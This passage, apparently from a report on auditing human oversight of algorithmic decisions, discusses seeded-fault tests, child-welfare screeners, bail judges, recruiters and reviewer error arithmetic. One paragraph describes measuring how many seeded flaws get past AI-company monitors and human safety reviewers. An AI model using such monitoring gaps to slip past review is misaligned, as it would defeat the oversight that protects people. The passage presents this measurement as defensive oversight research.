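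Litvak did not measure false alarms and could not say how closely the planted errors resembled those in real papers. An agency could make its planted errors more realistic by copying errors that claimants had already exposed on appeal. This sample would still be biased, because it would exclude errors that nobody noticed.

The auditor must also make sure that no claimant receives a planted refusal. The simplest way is to use closed cases that the reviewers cannot recognise. If the cases are still open, the agency has to hold back each letter until the auditor has removed the fault.

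A reviewer's catch rate covers only the cases that reach the reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies publish the share of seeded flaws that get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. It reports that less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. Even reviewers who caught every flaw they saw would give little protection if the monitors failed to pass on the important ones.

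### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally created something close to a seeded-fault test. In August 2016 the county began showing its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. Staff used the score, the call itself and the county's records to decide whether to send an investigator. The software miscalculated some inputs, so some calls received the wrong score.

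In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that staff saw for 11,802 referrals with the scores they should have seen. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Staff cannot have relied on the score alone, because the displayed scores were in the same range for both groups.

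Staff also resisted some scores that were too high. The tool marked certain calls for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. They investigated 66% of all marked calls, but 57% of those marked by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear resistance to overestimates outside the highest range of scores.

The recalculated score is only a prediction, so agreement with it does not prove that staff were right. The outcomes of the investigations are better evidence. Among investigated calls in the 11 to 15 range, more than half of those with scores that were too low led the agency to provide services, compared with 15% of the others.

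De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff did well partly because they could still consult the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the tool, and people hired later might do worse. The study looked back at past decisions, so it could not test either explanation. A controlled trial would have required showing staff wrong scores about real children, which the researchers consider unethical.

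The score in Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025) worked properly, so they could run a randomised trial in another American county. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the teams could consult a score predicting whether a child would enter foster care within two years. In a sample of 4,681, access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, even though the teams investigated the same share of families overall.

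The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills used software to analyse the teams' discussion notes and found signs that the score had directed attention to things it did not cover, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. The notes are much better evidence than a count of completed forms, because the teams wrote them while deciding and the researchers could compare them between randomly chosen groups. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone, but they had to model this comparison because the agency could not let the algorithm decide by itself.

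### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

The evidence from bail hearings is much less favourable to human judgment. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

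The researchers counted a release as a mistake if the defendant missed a court date or was arrested again. They could not see what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the records of judges who released more people. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that judges would not look worse just for being lenient.

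Judges' overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests.

Judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as judges who did not, and both groups overrode it for defendants who looked similar in the data. An auditor who saw only override rates could not have told the groups apart. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

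The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), their release rates fell by up to about 12 percentage points after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release. The better judges showed no such drop.

Override rates can change even when judgment does not improve. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges were probably responding to the election, but an auditor who saw only the fall in overrides might have concluded that they were becoming less independent or more careful.

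The bail and child-welfare results are compatible. The Allegheny screeners had heard the calls and could look up the data that the software had got wrong. The bail judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing and typically asked the defendant no questions. Their algorithm was also working normally, so the study does not show how they would have responded to a serious fault. The judges' overrides changed who went to jail, so they had counterfactual influence, but most of them used it badly.

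### Recruiters and tutors

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at a Danish job portal handled over 27 months. They measured how often women were selected relative to men, with 1 meaning equal rates. The ratio was 0.699 for the AI system's top recommendations, 0.813 when recruiters contacted candidates without using the recommendations, and 0.854 when recruiters looked at the recommendations and then did their own search.

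The lists also became more balanced as recruiters looked more closely. When recruiters used the recommendations, the ratio was 0.734 for candidates they only saw, 0.783 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted. This fits the idea that more effort led to better judgment, but recruiters chose which vacancies to handle with AI, so differences between vacancies may explain some of the pattern. An equal ratio also does not show that recruiters found the most suitable people.

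In the three-month study by Faas and colleagues, the university tutors had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. This target measured effort, and tutors could meet it without agreeing on what counted as a bad answer. One tutor realised they had seen opposite problems in two conversations, and said that feedback felt "like giving an opinion". Nobody could have calculated a meaningful catch rate for these tutors until the lecturer decided how the assistant should behave.

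Langer and colleagues expect a similar difficulty with fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. A benefits agency can test whether officers notice when a case uses the wrong month's income, because that error has a definite correction. The agency should not present a good result as proof that officers would also notice an unfair decision.

### Can anyone observe judgment?

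All this evidence is indirect, because nobody can watch another person form a judgment, but judgment can be tested, much as universities test knowledge with exams. An auditor can give some officers a correct draft and others the same draft with one fault, leaving the rest of the file unchanged. If officers approve the correct draft and reverse the faulty one, they are responding to the fact that should decide the claim, which is close to the tracking condition for meaningful human control. If their reversals also appear in the letters claimants receive, the officers have counterfactual influence.

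The test is less reliable for showing that an officer used no judgment. An officer who misses a fault may have thought about the claim and reached the wrong conclusion, like the dermatologists who misread the sources an AI system cited. A catch rate therefore measures whether judgment is good enough to stop errors, which is what matters to the claimant. To find out whether an officer formed any judgment, an auditor would learn more from answers recorded in advance and from interviews.

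### Gaming the tests

People will try to improve any number that their employer rewards. Officers may learn that test files have no telephone number, and managers may announce when a test is coming. Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation without concrete standards can justify almost any oversight arrangement afterwards as the best possible. An outside auditor should therefore choose the faults, change them regularly and set the pass mark before seeing the results.

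Seeded faults are still harder to game than review time. An officer who cannot recognise the test files has to check every file more carefully to catch more faults, which is what the agency wants. The officer could instead reject more drafts, but this would show up as more rejections of the correct drafts in the test.

The agency's other targets matter too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the AI should not harm the careers of staff who have throughput targets. Otherwise an officer might notice a fault and still approve the draft because correcting it would take twenty minutes.

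### When the machine is more accurate than the reviewer

The bail study supports a more serious objection, that good evidence of human judgment may show only that people are making decisions worse. *READY or Not* (2026) responds by treating the success rate of human review as something to measure or state as an explicit assumption, rather than taking for granted that review helps.

Suppose the machine improves and makes only five errors in 1,000 cases, while Reviewer B still reverses 70% of wrong decisions and 2.6% of right ones. B now corrects three or four errors but creates about 26, leaving roughly 28 errors instead of five. B's judgment is as good as before, but B has far fewer errors to correct. At these reversal rates, B's review does harm whenever the machine's error rate is below about 3.6%, if both kinds of error are equally serious.

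Removing B would put claimants at risk, because a machine that has been accurate can still develop a fault like the one in Allegheny County. If such a fault raised the number of errors to 100, B's review would reduce it to about 54.

A better solution is to send B's objections to a second officer and change a decision only if both object. If the second officer is as good as B and judges independently, they would reverse about 49% of wrong decisions (0.7 × 0.7) and fewer than 0.1% of right ones. With the accurate machine, errors would fall from five to about three, and the second officer would have to read only about 30 of the 1,000 files. With the less accurate machine, errors would fall from 100 to about 52. But officers who trained in the same office will probably share some mistakes, so the agency should test the pair on seeded faults before relying on this calculation.
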